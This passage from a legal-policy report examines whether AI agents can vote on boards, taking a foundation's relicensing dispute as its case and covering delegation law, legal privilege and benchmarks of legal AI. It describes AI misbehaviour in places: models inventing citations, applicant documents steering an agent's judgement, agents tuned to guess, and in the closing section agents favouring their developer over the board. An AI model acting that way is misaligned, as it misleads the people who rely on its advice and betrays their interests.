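Li's article *Artificial Fiduciaries* (2024) makes the most developed proposal. As Heminway (2026) summarises it in *Bots as Corporate Directors?*, Li would let AI agents serve as independent directors, always in a minority, and "in a capacity between a human fiduciary and a tool". Li aims to correct known weaknesses of human boards. Managers may serve themselves at the owners' expense, supposedly independent directors may not be independent, and the quality of boards varies. Li draws on a proposal by Bainbridge and Henderson (2014) for firms that would provide board services.

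Daeenabi (2025), in *Beyond Human Oversight*, relies more on freedom of contract. American business law usually lets owners arrange their affairs as they like, so Daeenabi argues that they should be able to choose AI directors. The paper also argues that the usual justifications for the natural-person rule fail and that changing the law would be quite simple. Kelley wants AI members with full decision-making authority to sit alongside human directors.

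The change is simple only if it is limited to eligibility. Li also proposes a minimum number of human directors, rules on term limits, contract renewal and voting rights, and a statutory right for shareholders to take legal action against artificial fiduciaries. Li concedes that fiduciary duty itself needs rethinking, since it is unclear what it would mean for software to act in good faith.

The Indian objection centres on that last difficulty. Bar and Bench's article argues that good faith means actual honesty, and that a system with no interests of its own cannot avoid a conflict of interest in the way the statute intends. A reformer could reply that courts might judge the AI member's conduct rather than its state of mind. Li moves in that direction by asking whether an artificial fiduciary's output meets an established standard. This approach is workable for carelessness, because a court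 can compare a decision with what a competent director would have done. It is less convincing for loyalty, because a director can make a reasonable-looking decision for a corrupt reason.

Li also answers other objections, including bias in the training data, reasoning that nobody can inspect, and human directors who give the AI member's view too much weight. Heminway finds the article important but is not convinced that boards should start commissioning AI colleagues, because too many questions remain open. She also asks how much Li's proposal differs from directors' existing use of public AI tools that were not built for board work. The legal difference is large, because a director who consults a tool still casts the vote, but the practical difference may be small if the director simply copies the tool's answer.

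One strong argument for reform is that some countries let companies serve as directors, which shows that a board can work without requiring every member to be human. But France, one of those countries, also requires a representative who is liable as a director would be. Its example supports a reform in which a named person answers for the AI member's vote, but gives little support to one in which nobody does.

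Delaware's bill on AI-run companies means the debate is no longer only theoretical. Lawrence Cunningham, who directs a corporate governance centre at the University of Delaware, told WHYY that the state's position in company law would make it irresponsible to ignore such companies. In the same report, *‘Not putting brakes on’*, Christopher Bruner of the University of Georgia objected that there was no overarching plan for the harm they could cause. The chair of the US House Oversight Committee has since demanded documents, according to WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware’s lack of transparency*, because he fears that the new form of company could protect AI companies and their investors from responsibility. Fasken says Delaware also has a financial motive, since company fees and taxes provide about a third of its revenue. Delaware could therefore pass the bill even if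 few businesses need an AI-run company.

### What an ineligible vote does to the decision

If an organisation seats an AI member unlawfully, its decisions may be void or voidable. A void decision has no legal effect from the start. A voidable decision stands unless someone entitled to challenge it persuades a court to set it aside. The organisation can often fix a voidable decision before that happens by properly approving it again.

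A void appointment does not make every later decision void. Company law often protects outsiders who dealt with a board in good faith, and courts may hold a company to the acts of a de facto director, someone who acts as a director without a valid appointment. In the UK, section 161 of the Companies Act 2006 upholds the acts of a person acting as a director even if the appointment is later found to be defective.

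An AI member fits these rules badly. It is not a person, and everyone knew that when they appointed it, so no hidden defect comes to light. In *Morris v Kanssen* (1946), the House of Lords refused to apply an earlier version of the British provision where there had been no real appointment, as opposed to a flawed one. A court would probably treat a void AI appointment the same way. It might instead look among the people who operate the system for a shadow director, a person whose instructions the board habitually follows.

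A court's simplest course is to strike out the ineligible votes and count the rest. In the foundation's case, that turns the 4 to 3 vote for relicensing into 2 to 3, and the motion fails. The foundation couldn't cure the defect by ratifying the decision, because ratification needs a valid majority and three of the five human members are against.

Decisions on which all the human members agree would survive such a recount, but they could still be challenged if the meeting lacked a quorum. The licence board needs five members for a quorum and has exactly five human members. If one of them is absent, the minutes will show six members present, but only four will be eligible, so the meeting will be below its quorum. Any decision made there would be open to challenge, even a routine licence exception that nobody opposed. Members miss meetings far more often than they split 3 to 2, so over a year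 the quorum could put many more decisions in doubt than the vote count does.

A developer who had already released software under the new licence might be able to hold the foundation to that licence, under the rules that protect outsiders who act in good faith. But those rules could not replace the missing permission of the 38 contributors the foundation never reached.

Until the law where the foundation is incorporated clearly allows AI members, the foundation should count only its human members when determining the quorum and the majority, and record the AI votes separately as opinions. The minutes would then record that the relicensing motion failed by 2 votes to 3, with two AI opinions in favour.

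## Sort the decisions that can be delegated from those that cannot

If the foundation records its AI votes as opinions, its human members can check each opinion against the papers before voting. They can also adopt every opinion without reading anything, in which case the AI agent is in effect deciding. The law generally allows members to consider advice but restricts them in letting an adviser decide for them, whether the adviser is a person or an AI agent. The limits on delegation therefore matter even to an organisation that never gives an AI system a seat.

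### Taking advice and giving up the decision

Delegating a decision means giving someone else the power to make it. A director who asks a lawyer whether two licences conflict, and votes after considering the answer, has relied on advice to become better informed but has kept the power to decide. If the director instead promises in advance to vote however the lawyer recommends, the director has given up the decision, even though they still cast the vote.

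Under Delaware's *General Corporation Law, § 141*, directors are "fully protected" when they rely in good faith on the corporation's records or on reports from its officers, employees and board committees. They may also rely on an outside adviser if the corporation chose the adviser with reasonable care and the directors reasonably believe the subject is within the adviser's expertise. *Experts and the Defense of Reliance in Delaware Corporate Law* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes good faith as the most important and trickiest of these conditions.

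An AI agent does not fit this list easily, because it is not an officer or an employee, and probably not a "person" with professional competence. A director is safer relying on a staff lawyer who uses the agent to compare two licences, checks the result and presents it as the lawyer's own report. A report from a licence committee with AI members may not count as a committee report, because Delaware's board committees consist of directors. Directors may still read an AI agent's analysis, but they can't be sure the statute will protect them if the analysis is wrong.

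Section 173 of Britain's *Companies Act 2006* requires every director to "exercise independent judgment". The law firm RPC explains in *Oscars 2026* that directors may still rely on advice if they decide for themselves whether to follow it. The section also allows a director to comply with an agreement that the company has properly made and that restricts the directors' future discretion, or to act in a way that the company's constitution authorises. According to the government's *Companies Act 2006 Explanatory Notes* (2006), the section gives directors no power to delegate, so that power has to come from the constitution.

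A company might therefore write into its constitution that directors must follow an AI agent on licensing questions. That could answer a complaint under section 173, but directors would still owe separate duties to use reasonable care and to promote the company's success. A director who followed an opinion they knew to be wrong would probably breach both. The exceptions would help even less with an informal veto like Vital's, because an understanding among directors is neither an agreement made by the company nor part of its constitution.

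Under the German Federal Court of Justice's ISION decision, as Freshfields summarises it, a board must do four things before it relies on an expert: select the expert carefully, define the task clearly, check that the answer is plausible and assess it independently. Some German-language scholars would apply the same steps to AI systems. Freshfields adds that a system need not be fully explainable, provided the directors can critically assess its results and reject them if necessary. Directors can often do this on a licensing question, because they can read the clauses the agent cites in both licences.

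Directors must also supervise what they lawfully delegate. In March 2026 an Australian judge, Michael Lee, ruled on a case that the companies regulator, ASIC, had brought against former directors and officers of Star Entertainment, a casino operator. He found that the former chief executive and general counsel had breached their duties, and dismissed the claims against the non-executive directors. But he also said that directors cannot let management's advice replace their own examination of an important matter that belongs to the board. ASIC's chair, Longo (2026), drew attention to that remark in *It's tough being a director*, and to another, that directors can't excuse themselves by pointing to the volume of information they receive. That volume is one of the main reasons to use an AI agent. A licence board may ask an agent to summarise 400 pages, but its members remain responsible for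 examining the question.

### Bell on AI and directors' duties

Andrew Bell, the Chief Justice of New South Wales, applied Australia's rules to AI in his May 2026 Harold Ford Memorial Lecture, *Corporate Responsibility and Directors’ Duties in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Bell, 2026). He was speaking outside court and offered only general observations, so no court has to follow them.

Australian directors may delegate their powers to a committee, a director, an employee or "any other person". Bell concludes that they have no power to delegate to an AI system, because it is not a person. He is less certain about a board that delegates to an employee who then uses AI. The directors are responsible for the employee's actions unless they reasonably believed that the employee was reliable and competent. Bell leaves open whether the employee must also be competent in using AI, and whether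 letting AI do the whole task makes a lawful delegation unlawful. The delegation should probably be unlawful if the employee adds nothing, because otherwise a board could avoid the rule by having somebody forward the AI's answers.

Australian law also presumes that a director's reliance on a suitable employee or expert was reasonable, but only if the director independently assessed the advice. Bell doubts that the presumption reliably covers AI output, because the expert must be a person. He also asks how a director could independently assess an answer when nobody can inspect the data and reasoning behind it.

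The business judgement rule protects directors from liability for honest decisions that turn out badly. To use it in Australia, a director must act in good faith for a proper purpose, have no material personal interest in the matter, be adequately informed, and rationally believe that the decision is in the company's best interests. Bell thinks it "extremely doubtful" that a director who simply adopts an AI system's recommendation could use this defence, because the director must have made a conscious decision and have some arguable reasoning to support it. To meet that test, a director would need to explain, for example, why Apache-2.0's patent terms suit a project, rather than only report that the agent recommended the licence. Delaware's courts likewise defer to directors who act loyally and carefully, according to the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way*.

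Some academics expect the same rule to push directors towards AI. Bell cites Patrick O'Malley, who suggests that the rule's protection will increasingly depend on whether directors used every AI tool that could have helped. Freshfields describes a similar discussion in Europe about sectors where AI becomes standard. Bell accepts that consulting AI may help directors to support their decision, especially one that involves a lot of data. But he thinks a duty to consult all the information AI can find may be too prescriptive, because what matters is whether the board has enough reliable information to decide. Even if such a duty developed, directors would have to read an AI agent's analysis but could still reject it.

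Bell suggests that boards require managers to disclose when they have used AI to prepare a report, how they checked the output and whether they consider it reliable. A licence board could ask the same of whoever operates its AI agent. Bell is more critical of Vital because he finds its apparent veto hard to reconcile with a board that decides collectively.

### Whether an AI member is a delegate

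A supporter of AI seats could object that these rules apply to powers that directors hand over, whereas an AI member, like the human members, gets its seat from whoever appoints the board. On this view, the rules don't forbid the seat because no director has delegated anything.

This is a good answer to the charge that the human members gave up their votes. In the foundation's case, all five voted as they thought best. But the argument assumes that the appointing body can give software a seat, which company law usually doesn't allow. It works best in an unincorporated project, whose maintainers can agree to seat an AI agent.

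It fails if the appointing body is itself a board using its own powers. If the foundation's directors created the licence board and chose its members, they delegated every licence decision. They are then responsible for supervising those decisions, and they need a legal power to delegate to each member they chose.

Direct appointment also leaves open who controls the vote, a doubt Ospanov raised about SKAI's operators. If an operator's instructions largely determine how an AI member votes, the appointing body has in effect given the seat to someone it never chose.

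### Public licensing authorities

A public authority, such as a patent office, gets its powers from a statute that usually names the official who must decide. In British law, civil servants may take most decisions in a minister's name without formal delegation. The Court of Appeal reasoned in *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943) that ministers have too much work to do it all personally and that they answer to Parliament for what their officials do. That reasoning applies poorly to an AI agent, which is not an official working under the minister. An official who uses an AI agent and then decides is in a much stronger legal position.

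In *U.S. Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004), a federal appeals court held that a U.S. agency may normally delegate decisions to its own staff, but to outside bodies only if Congress has authorised it. A court might treat an AI agent as the agency's equipment. But if an outside company runs the AI agent and the agent exercises real discretion, using it looks more like delegating to an outside body.

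The Australian case *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) shows the risk to people who rely on a computer-generated letter. A tax official entered information into a system that produced a letter from a template. The letter appeared to let Pintarich settle his tax debt, including interest, with a lump sum, and he paid it. The tax office later demanded more interest. The Full Federal Court held, by two to one, that nobody had decided to waive the interest. A decision required somebody to reach a conclusion through a mental process and express it outwardly, and the official had never reached one about the interest. Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal idea of a decision has to keep up with automation. The High Court refused permission to appeal.

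Under the majority's test, if an AI agent issued a licence without any official considering the application, the authority might not have made a decision at all. The person who relied on the licence could then lose it. Legislation can prevent this. Australia's Patents Act, for example, lets the Commissioner of Patents arrange for computer programs to make decisions under the Commissioner's control, and treats those decisions as the Commissioner's own. A public authority should look for a provision like this before it lets an AI agent decide anything.

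### Automated decisions about individuals

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to private organisations as well as public ones. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. These decisions still require safeguards, which for contracts and consent include the right to have a human intervene and to contest the decision.

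An organisation may not avoid Article 22 by having a person take the last step. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated scores that lenders used to decide on loans. It argued that the lenders made the decisions. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. For the same reason, an AI adviser's opinion on an individual's application could count as an automated decision if the human members nearly always follow it.

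Many licensing votes fall outside Article 22 because they are not about a particular human being. A vote to approve a licence text concerns a document, and a company that asks for an exception has no rights under the article. An individual developer might have rights under it if the body withdraws their permission. If five human members seriously considered the developer's case, that would be good evidence that the decision was not solely automated.

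The rule is also under revision. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that an organisation could rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the same decision. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 already goes further by allowing fully automated decisions in more cases if the organisation provides safeguards, though it keeps stricter limits for sensitive data such as health records.

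### Rules on practising law

Many countries reserve some legal work for qualified lawyers, so an organisation can't delegate that work to an AI agent however well the agent performs. These rules mostly cover advising or representing somebody else. People who aren't lawyers can sit on licence boards because voting on their own organisation's licence isn't advising a client.

An AI agent that told individual contributors whether they had to consent to a licence change would come closer to practising law. American states define legal practice differently, and often broadly. In England, the Legal Services Act 2007 reserves certain activities, such as conducting litigation, for authorised people, but anyone can give most legal advice. Germany restricts services that involve a legal examination of another person's individual case. In 2021 its Federal Court of Justice allowed an online contract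 generator, Smartlaw, because the program assembled standard text from users' answers and did not examine their individual cases. That reasoning would give less protection to an AI agent that analysed one contributor's position.

Litigation has a stricter limit. The US Supreme Court noted in *Rowland v. California Men's Colony* (1993) that a corporation can appear in federal court only through a licensed lawyer. The foundation's board can vote to sue, but a lawyer must then conduct the case.

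### Keeping legal advice confidential

A governance body that decides legal questions receives advice from lawyers. In the United States, attorney-client privilege lets a client withhold confidential communications with a lawyer from an opponent or the government. The client can lose the privilege by sharing the advice with an outsider. Work product protection is separate and covers material prepared for litigation.

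The most worrying ruling for boards is *United States v. Heppner* (Rakoff, 2026), a criminal case in New York. Bradley Heppner, a company executive charged with fraud, had used the consumer version of Claude, Anthropic's AI system, to work on his defence, though his lawyers had not asked him to. Judge Rakoff held that neither privilege nor work product protected the roughly 31 resulting documents. Claude was not a lawyer, and Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to collect users' inputs, train on them and disclose them to third parties. Rakoff added that if Heppner had typed in privileged information from his lawyers, he had waived the privilege by sharing it. A director who pastes a lawyer's memo into a consumer chatbot could therefore lose protection for the advice as well as for the chat.

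Other American courts have been more protective. Perkins Coie's *Heppner and Gilbarco* reports that in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a federal court in Michigan held that AI platforms are "tools, not persons", so a woman representing herself had not waived work-product protection by using them. Mintz (2026) describes a similar result in *Morgan v. V2X*.

These rulings conflict with *Heppner* less than they seem to. McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI's Evidentiary Issues* (2026) points out that the Michigan judge did not address attorney-client privilege. Work-product protection usually survives disclosure to someone who is not an opponent, while disclosure to almost any outsider can end attorney-client privilege. The civil rules also protect material that a party prepares without a lawyer, and Mondaq's *Are Your Conversations With AI Shielded From Discovery?* treats this difference from criminal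 cases as central. *Warner* therefore offers little assurance to a board that wants to show its lawyers' advice to an AI member.

A business account with strict terms is safer, but how much safer is uncertain. *Heppner* did not decide how to treat a closed business system, according to Mondaq's *Is Your AI Chat History Discoverable?*. Rakoff also suggested that the answer might differ if a lawyer had directed the client to use the AI system, because the system might then resemble an expert assisting the lawyer. Gunderson Dettmer's *AI Tools And Confidentiality*, a law firm's guide from October 2026, advises that terms restricting training, retention and disclosure can support a claim of confidentiality but do not create privilege by themselves.

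*Watch out for AI's potential impact on legal privilege* (Jacklin-Levin, 2026) reports that the issue has also reached courts in South Africa and the United Kingdom. In Australia, Bell says one risk of recording meetings with AI is accidentally waiving privilege over advice in board papers.

A director might consult a chatbot once, but an AI member would normally receive every paper, including the advice on lawsuits, so the exposure would become routine. The foundation should have its lawyers approve the system and the supplier's contract before the AI member receives any legal advice. If the lawyers refuse, the AI member will have to vote without advice that the human members have read, which is a strong reason not to count its vote.

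A court order can create the same problem. In *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals*, an American court barred the parties from using open-loop AI tools on any material they had exchanged, and required secure, closed systems instead. Smith (2026), in *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals Results in Case-Specific Ban on Open-Loop AI Tools*, describes the aim as preventing permanent exposure of the data. Smith wrote this for Everlaw, which sells software for handling such material. Under a similar order, an AI member running on an open system could not read the other side's documents before voting on a settlement.

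### Which licensing decisions to delegate

The table scores six kinds of licensing decision from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on how much judgement they need (discretion), how hard they are to undo, and how much they affect people outside the organisation. A 3 in any column is a good reason to keep the decision with human members, so adding the scores would be misleading. The scores are rough, and an unusual case can deserve a different one.

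| Decision | Discretion | Difficulty of undoing it | Effect on outsiders | Suitable role for an AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching a licence to an approved list | 1 | 1: the project can usually replace the component | 1 | Decide, while a person checks samples and handles objections |
| Approving a new licence | 3 | 2: projects may already have adopted it | 1 | Compare the text with the criteria and with older licences |
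| Granting a licence exception | 2 | 2: projects may have built on the component | 2 | Recommend, with a human decision on each request |
| Relicensing a project | 3 | 3: released copies usually keep their licence | 3: contributors own their code | Trace contributors and draft requests for consent |
| Granting a patent licence | 3 | 3: the grant may be irrevocable | 2 | Find the patents and compare proposed terms |
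| Starting or settling a lawsuit | 3 | 3: a settlement is usually final | 3 | Organise documents, if the lawyers and the court allow it |

Matching is the only decision in the table that an organisation can safely leave to an AI agent, because people already made the judgement when they wrote the list. CNCF's automatic approval of certain components works on this principle. If a licence differs from the listed text by even one clause, the agent should pass the request to a person, who must judge whether the difference matters.

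Exceptions are borderline. If a body often grants the same exception on the same conditions, it can turn those conditions into a rule and let the agent apply it. Approving a new licence has little effect on outsiders, but it stays with people because it depends so heavily on judgement. The body can ask for a recommendation first, as OSI's board asks its licence committee for one.

The foundation's licence change scores 3 in every column. The foundation also can't defend the 4 to 3 result as reliance on advice, because the reliance rules protect people who consider advice and then make the decision themselves. Three of the five human members considered the question and voted no. An AI agent could still help search for the 38 missing contributors and identify the code each wrote, so that a lawyer could judge which contributions need consent.

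## Test the agent's legal judgement and its loyalty

To vote sensibly on the foundation's licence change, an AI member has to work out what the foundation can do about the code of the 38 contributors it cannot reach. Parts of that problem follow rules, so a person can check the answer, but others need judgement, and two good lawyers might differ on them. An agent may apply the rules well and still judge badly, so the foundation should test both abilities.

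### The 38 missing contributors as a legal problem

The agent would first have to establish who owns the missing contributors' code. The project's version history records who submitted each change, so the agent can follow rules to list their changes and find which of their lines survive in the current version. Deciding who owns those lines takes judgement. An employer may own the copyright, depending on the contract and the country's law, and a company email address is only a hint of that. A contributor may also have copied the code from somebody else, or died and left the copyright to heirs.

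Some of the contributions may be too slight for copyright. An agent could apply a threshold like LLVM's ten lines once a board has adopted one. Without a threshold, it must judge originality, and length is a poor guide to originality. Two hundred lines may only list standard values, and several short fixes by one person may add up to something original.

The foundation could replace the rest. Copyright protects how code is written, not what it does, so someone else may write new code that does the same job if they don't copy the original. Having an AI agent write it is risky. *On the Possibility of Breaking Copyleft Licenses When Reusing Code* (2025) reports that ChatGPT produced potentially infringing code in at most 3.35% of cases. But in one example, ChatGPT wrote a very different function when given only the function's description, and closely mirrored the original when also given the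 surrounding code. An agent repairing the foundation's project would normally have the surrounding code. Software can measure how similar the old and new versions are, but deciding whether the similarity amounts to copying takes judgement.

Checking how the two licences fit together is mostly a matter of following rules, provided the rules are precise enough. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) lists a strong copyleft licence followed by a permissive one, the order in the foundation's change, as a violation, and the reverse order as compatible. The reverse order usually is compatible, but the Free Software Foundation considers Apache-2.0 incompatible with version 2 of the GPL. The paper warns that compatibility can depend on the version, the jurisdiction and legal advice. An agent that had learned only the general pattern could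 tell the foundation that it may add Apache-2.0 code to its GPL-2.0-only project.

Assessing the remaining risk is almost entirely a matter of judgement. A missing contributor might never appear, might appear and be content with a credit, or might sue a company that relied on the new licence. The board has to decide how likely each outcome is and whether it's fair to expose users to that risk, though even a low risk doesn't give the foundation any permission it lacks.

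The motion that both AI members supported therefore could not lawfully take effect as written. A competent adviser would have proposed a conditional motion to change the licence only after each owner had agreed or their code had been removed or replaced. Noticing this without prompting is a better test of an agent's legal ability than summarising the two licences.

### Studies of models reading software licences

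Language models are fairly good at extracting the terms of a licence. In *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built LiAgent, a system in which one AI agent lists what a licence says users can, cannot or must do, and another repairs any contradictions. They scored it by F1, which combines the share of reported terms that are correct with the share of real terms that the system finds. The best version scored 88% on 124 ordinary open-source licences and 89% on 16 licences written for AI models. An earlier tool scored 76% and 81%. Wang and colleagues then altered one term at a time, to make it harder for a model to rely on its memory of a famous licence, and the scores fell only to 86% and 88%. The models they used, such as GPT-4o, are old by late 2026, and newer ones may do better.

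The results were less clear when Wang and colleagues reported 60 apparent licence conflicts to real projects. Developers confirmed 11, denied 9 and had not answered the other 40. A developer's reply isn't a legal ruling, but a board would want a better record than 11 confirmations in 20 replies before acting on such reports.

Part of the trouble may be how the researchers defined a conflict. They counted one when a project under the MIT licence, a short permissive licence, depended on a model under Apache-2.0. Developers routinely combine material under these two licences by keeping each one's notices. The study's method compares the licences term by term and flags a project if its own licence requires less than the licence of something it depends on. But the project's MIT licence covers only its own code, and the Apache-2.0 terms still apply to the model. An agent that applied this rule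 could extract every term correctly and still give the board a wrong answer.

Cui, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Large Language Models for Analyzing Open Source License Conflicts*, trained a small model on 3,238 licences. It reached an F1 of 85.58% on licence terms. On 500 popular GitHub projects, their tool had a false positive rate of 5.88% and a false negative rate of 2.47%. These rates are good enough for a first screening if a person reviews what the tool flags.

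Much of this work may not need a language model. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a conventional rule engine with almost 200 clauses and reports that it can solve 86.4% of the licence conflicts in software applications. A rule engine gives the same answer every time, and anyone can read its rules. If most of a licence board's work is matching and conflict checking, a rule engine is probably a better choice than an AI member.

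Unfamiliar licences are harder for models. *Representing license permissiveness with partial orders* (Oderinwale, Atkinson and colleagues, 2026) had language models compare all 4,278 pairs of 93 licences and say which was more permissive, or whether the two were equal or could not be compared. The models agreed 91% to 94% of the time, and 98.6% to 99.4% when the researchers gave popular licences more weight. Popular licences may have appeared more often in the training data, or they may be clearer. A board that reviews new licences would mostly review texts that were not in any model's training data. Agreement is also weak evidence that the models are right, since they can share a mistake.

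Oderinwale and colleagues also extracted individual features from a larger set of licences. For 220 of these licences, the text alone did not establish whether the licence was compatible with the GPL. The foundation's case shows why. The answer there depends partly on the Free Software Foundation's published view of Apache-2.0, which an agent might miss if its papers included only the two licences.

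### Tests of professional legal work

Recent models get most parts of a legal task right but often miss something a lawyer would consider essential. Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, publishes a benchmark in which an agent passes a task only if the legal work it produces meets every criterion that experts set. In Harvey's *Legal Agent Benchmark initial results*, from May 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, fully passed 7.1% of the tasks. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) tested 28 models on its own version of the benchmark. The top model, Claude Fable 5, met 93.6% of the individual criteria but fully passed only 14.2% of the tasks, and 13 models passed none.

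These two figures are compatible because small chances of error add up across a task. If a task had 30 criteria and an agent had an independent 93.6% chance of meeting each, it would have a 0.936^30, or about 14%, chance of meeting them all. This is only an illustration, since real errors tend to cluster and the number of criteria varies. How much the 14.2% matters to a board depends on what the agent missed. A relicensing memo that gets 29 points right but overlooks the missing owners is worse than no memo, because the members may trust it.

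Agents score much higher on a different test. Mercor's *Best AI models for corporate lawyer agents* ranks GPT-6 Astra first, with 73.4% of tasks passed at the first attempt and a mean score of 88.9%. The tasks and grading differ from Harvey's, and Astra is newer than the models in the July test, so the gap between the two pass rates doesn't measure progress. Cheaper models remain far behind. When Vals AI (2026), an evaluation company, ran Harvey's benchmark in November, the models ranked 40th to 44th passed between 1.67% and 4.17% of the tasks. A foundation that seats an agent therefore needs results for the exact model it will run, and new results if the supplier switches to a smaller model to save money.

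None of these scores is specific to licensing. Vals AI also has a legal research benchmark, described in *Thomson* (2026). Practising lawyers wrote and reviewed its questions, and each answer must satisfy between 1 and 31 required points, averaging 9.35. The primary score gives no credit for a partly correct answer, because such an answer can look sound while leaving out something critical. The 208 questions in the held-out test set cover eight practice areas, including immigration, family and commercial law, but not intellectual property.

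The form of a question also affects how well models answer it. In *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark on Chinese law, most strong models scored higher on exam questions than on consultations, where the model has to find out what the client wants and organise the facts. A request for a licence exception is more like a consultation, because the applicant describes a problem in their own way and the board has to find the legal question in it.

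### Comparison with judges

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) repeated with GPT-4o an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 US federal judges. The subjects decided a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. The experimenters used four versions of the case, varying whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether the lower court had followed precedent. GPT-4o's decisions depended strongly on precedent and not on sympathy, while the human judges showed the opposite pattern.

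Whether that makes GPT-4o the better judge depends on the decision. Two companies that ask for the same licence exception on the same facts should get the same answer, however likeable their representatives are, and an agent that follows precedent closely would help with that. But OSI's reviewers can reject a licence without naming a criterion that it breaks, and an agent that only applied the written criteria would approve that licence. The experiment tested one model from 2024 on a single invented case, so it shows a tendency of that model and gives no error rate for legal decisions in general.

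According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner argued in an April 2026 lecture that language models are unlikely to replace human judges soon, even though they are becoming more sophisticated.

### Invented citations

Language models sometimes invent sources, and courts keep finding them in filings. Damien Charlotin, a researcher and law lecturer in Paris, maintains a public database of such cases. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at about 712 decisions in December 2025, some 90% of them from that year. By early May 2026 Charlotin had identified 1,398. The legal technology vendor Vaquill (2026) found 2,184 on 12 October, roughly three times the December total. Of these, 1,492 were in the United States.

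The database mostly counts decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on invented material, although Charlotin also includes some where AI use was only alleged. It can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI and got right. Some of the growth may also come from judges checking more often.

People who decide cases have made the same mistake as the parties. In April 2026 a Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award because it relied on authorities that do not exist. In May the Supreme Court of Georgia threw out a trial court's order. Charlotin lists both the prosecutor and the judge in that case as having used AI. An invented source can therefore get a body's decision overturned as well as damage its reputation.

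Specialist tools reduce the problem but don't remove it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, who found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools that retrieve real documents before they answer. Later versions may be better, but some of the orders that Charlotin lists for April 2026 involve invented cases from lawyers who had used legal products by LexisNexis and CoCounsel.

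A licence board rarely cites court cases, so an agent advising one is more likely to invent a clause, an earlier board decision or a contributor's consent than a court case. The board can easily catch most of these inventions by requiring an exact quotation and a link to the record for every source, then using ordinary software to check that the words match. Somebody still has to read the passage, because an agent can quote a real clause and misstate its effect.

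### AI boards in a simulated meeting

Relicensing is also a strategic choice, since it affects who will use and contribute to the project. *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?* presents the best-known experiment on AI boards, which concerns strategy. Stanislav Shekshnia of the business school INSEAD and Valery Yakubovich of Wharton had six boards of human executives and one board of AI chatbots discuss the same business case. The AI agents followed normal board procedure and shared a structured memory of the discussion.

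*Aye, robot* (Stern, 2026) reports that each board had the same agenda and a two-hour meeting. Human experts and AI assessors rated the boards on eight criteria, including decision quality, use of facts, fairness of process and the chair's performance. The AI board did better on almost all of them. The assessors said the human directors had made little use of the papers and had "hesitated and circled around options without landing on a clear strategy". They found the AI board weaker on informal and personal matters such as building trust.

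The experiment is decent evidence that a group of AI agents can read the papers, cite them and produce a clear plan, but much weaker evidence that the plan was right. The assessors rated the discussion and its output, and nobody carried out the decisions. A single AI board also gives little indication of how much the results would vary if the researchers ran it again, and AI assessors may favour text that resembles their own. The criteria also reward decisiveness, even though it would have been sensible for a board to hesitate over the foundation's motion because nobody had found 38 of the owners.

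In their article, the researchers recommend AI boards for rehearsing discussions and finding blind spots, but don't expect them to replace human boards. Yakubovich told Stern that he couldn't see when people would be sure that AI would avoid major mistakes, and asked where to place humans to catch a mistake before it spreads. The experiment compared all-human boards with an all-AI one, so it didn't test a mixed board like the foundation's.

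Better evidence on strategy comes from predictions that researchers can later check. NYU Stern's *Can AI Outperform Humans at Strategic Decision-Making?* reports that Aticus Peterson, Felipe Csaszar and Daniel Wilde asked models and experienced people to forecast in real time which new ventures would succeed. The best models were significantly more accurate than the people, and they could not have learned the outcomes in training because the outcomes did not exist yet. But a venture's success is easier to score than a licence decision, which may involve a choice between wider adoption and stronger protection for users' freedom. Forecasting skill would help an agent estimate how many companies would adopt the project under Apache-2.0, but not judge how much weight the board should give to that adoption.

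### What the scores leave out

An agent's answer should not change when somebody rewords the question without changing its meaning. *Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein, 2026) examines proposals to have language models interpret contracts and statutes. It concludes that the models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers, partly because the published results were brittle and often arbitrary. A speaker in Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges* similarly objected to the "inherently random and arbitrary choices" in the design of the models. Human members are inconsistent too, but a foundation can put the same question to an agent 20 times in different words before the meeting. If the answers split 11 to 9, the foundation should not count the agent's next answer as a vote.

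Most tests also supply the facts needed to answer. A real board often lacks them, and its papers may not show what is missing. If the foundation's staff had written only that "contributors have been consulted", a good member would have asked how many had replied, but an agent that treats the papers as complete would start weighing the merits of Apache-2.0 without asking. An applicant's documents can also influence an agent's judgement, whether or not the applicant intends it.

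Knowing when not to decide is a separate skill. For example, a member should abstain or ask for a lawyer if the question depends on a foreign employment contract that nobody has seen. A benchmark that gives no credit for abstaining rewards guessing, and an agent tuned to do well on it may also guess when it votes. *LLM Agents in Law* (2026), a survey, finds that tests with fixed answers don't capture how well agents handle long tasks, interact or follow correct procedure. It suggests that policy could require a human lawyer to sign off when agents do real legal work.

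### Whose interests the agent serves

Loyalty needs a separate test, because an agent that understands licences perfectly can still favour somebody other than the foundation. The most obvious candidate is the company that developed the model, since AI developers have a direct interest in open-source licences. Oderinwale and colleagues mention a 2022 class action alleging that the creation of the AI coding systems Codex and Copilot breached open-source licences. They also describe OpenClaw, an AI agent project whose MIT licence let companies such as OpenAI adapt it and release it on more closed terms.

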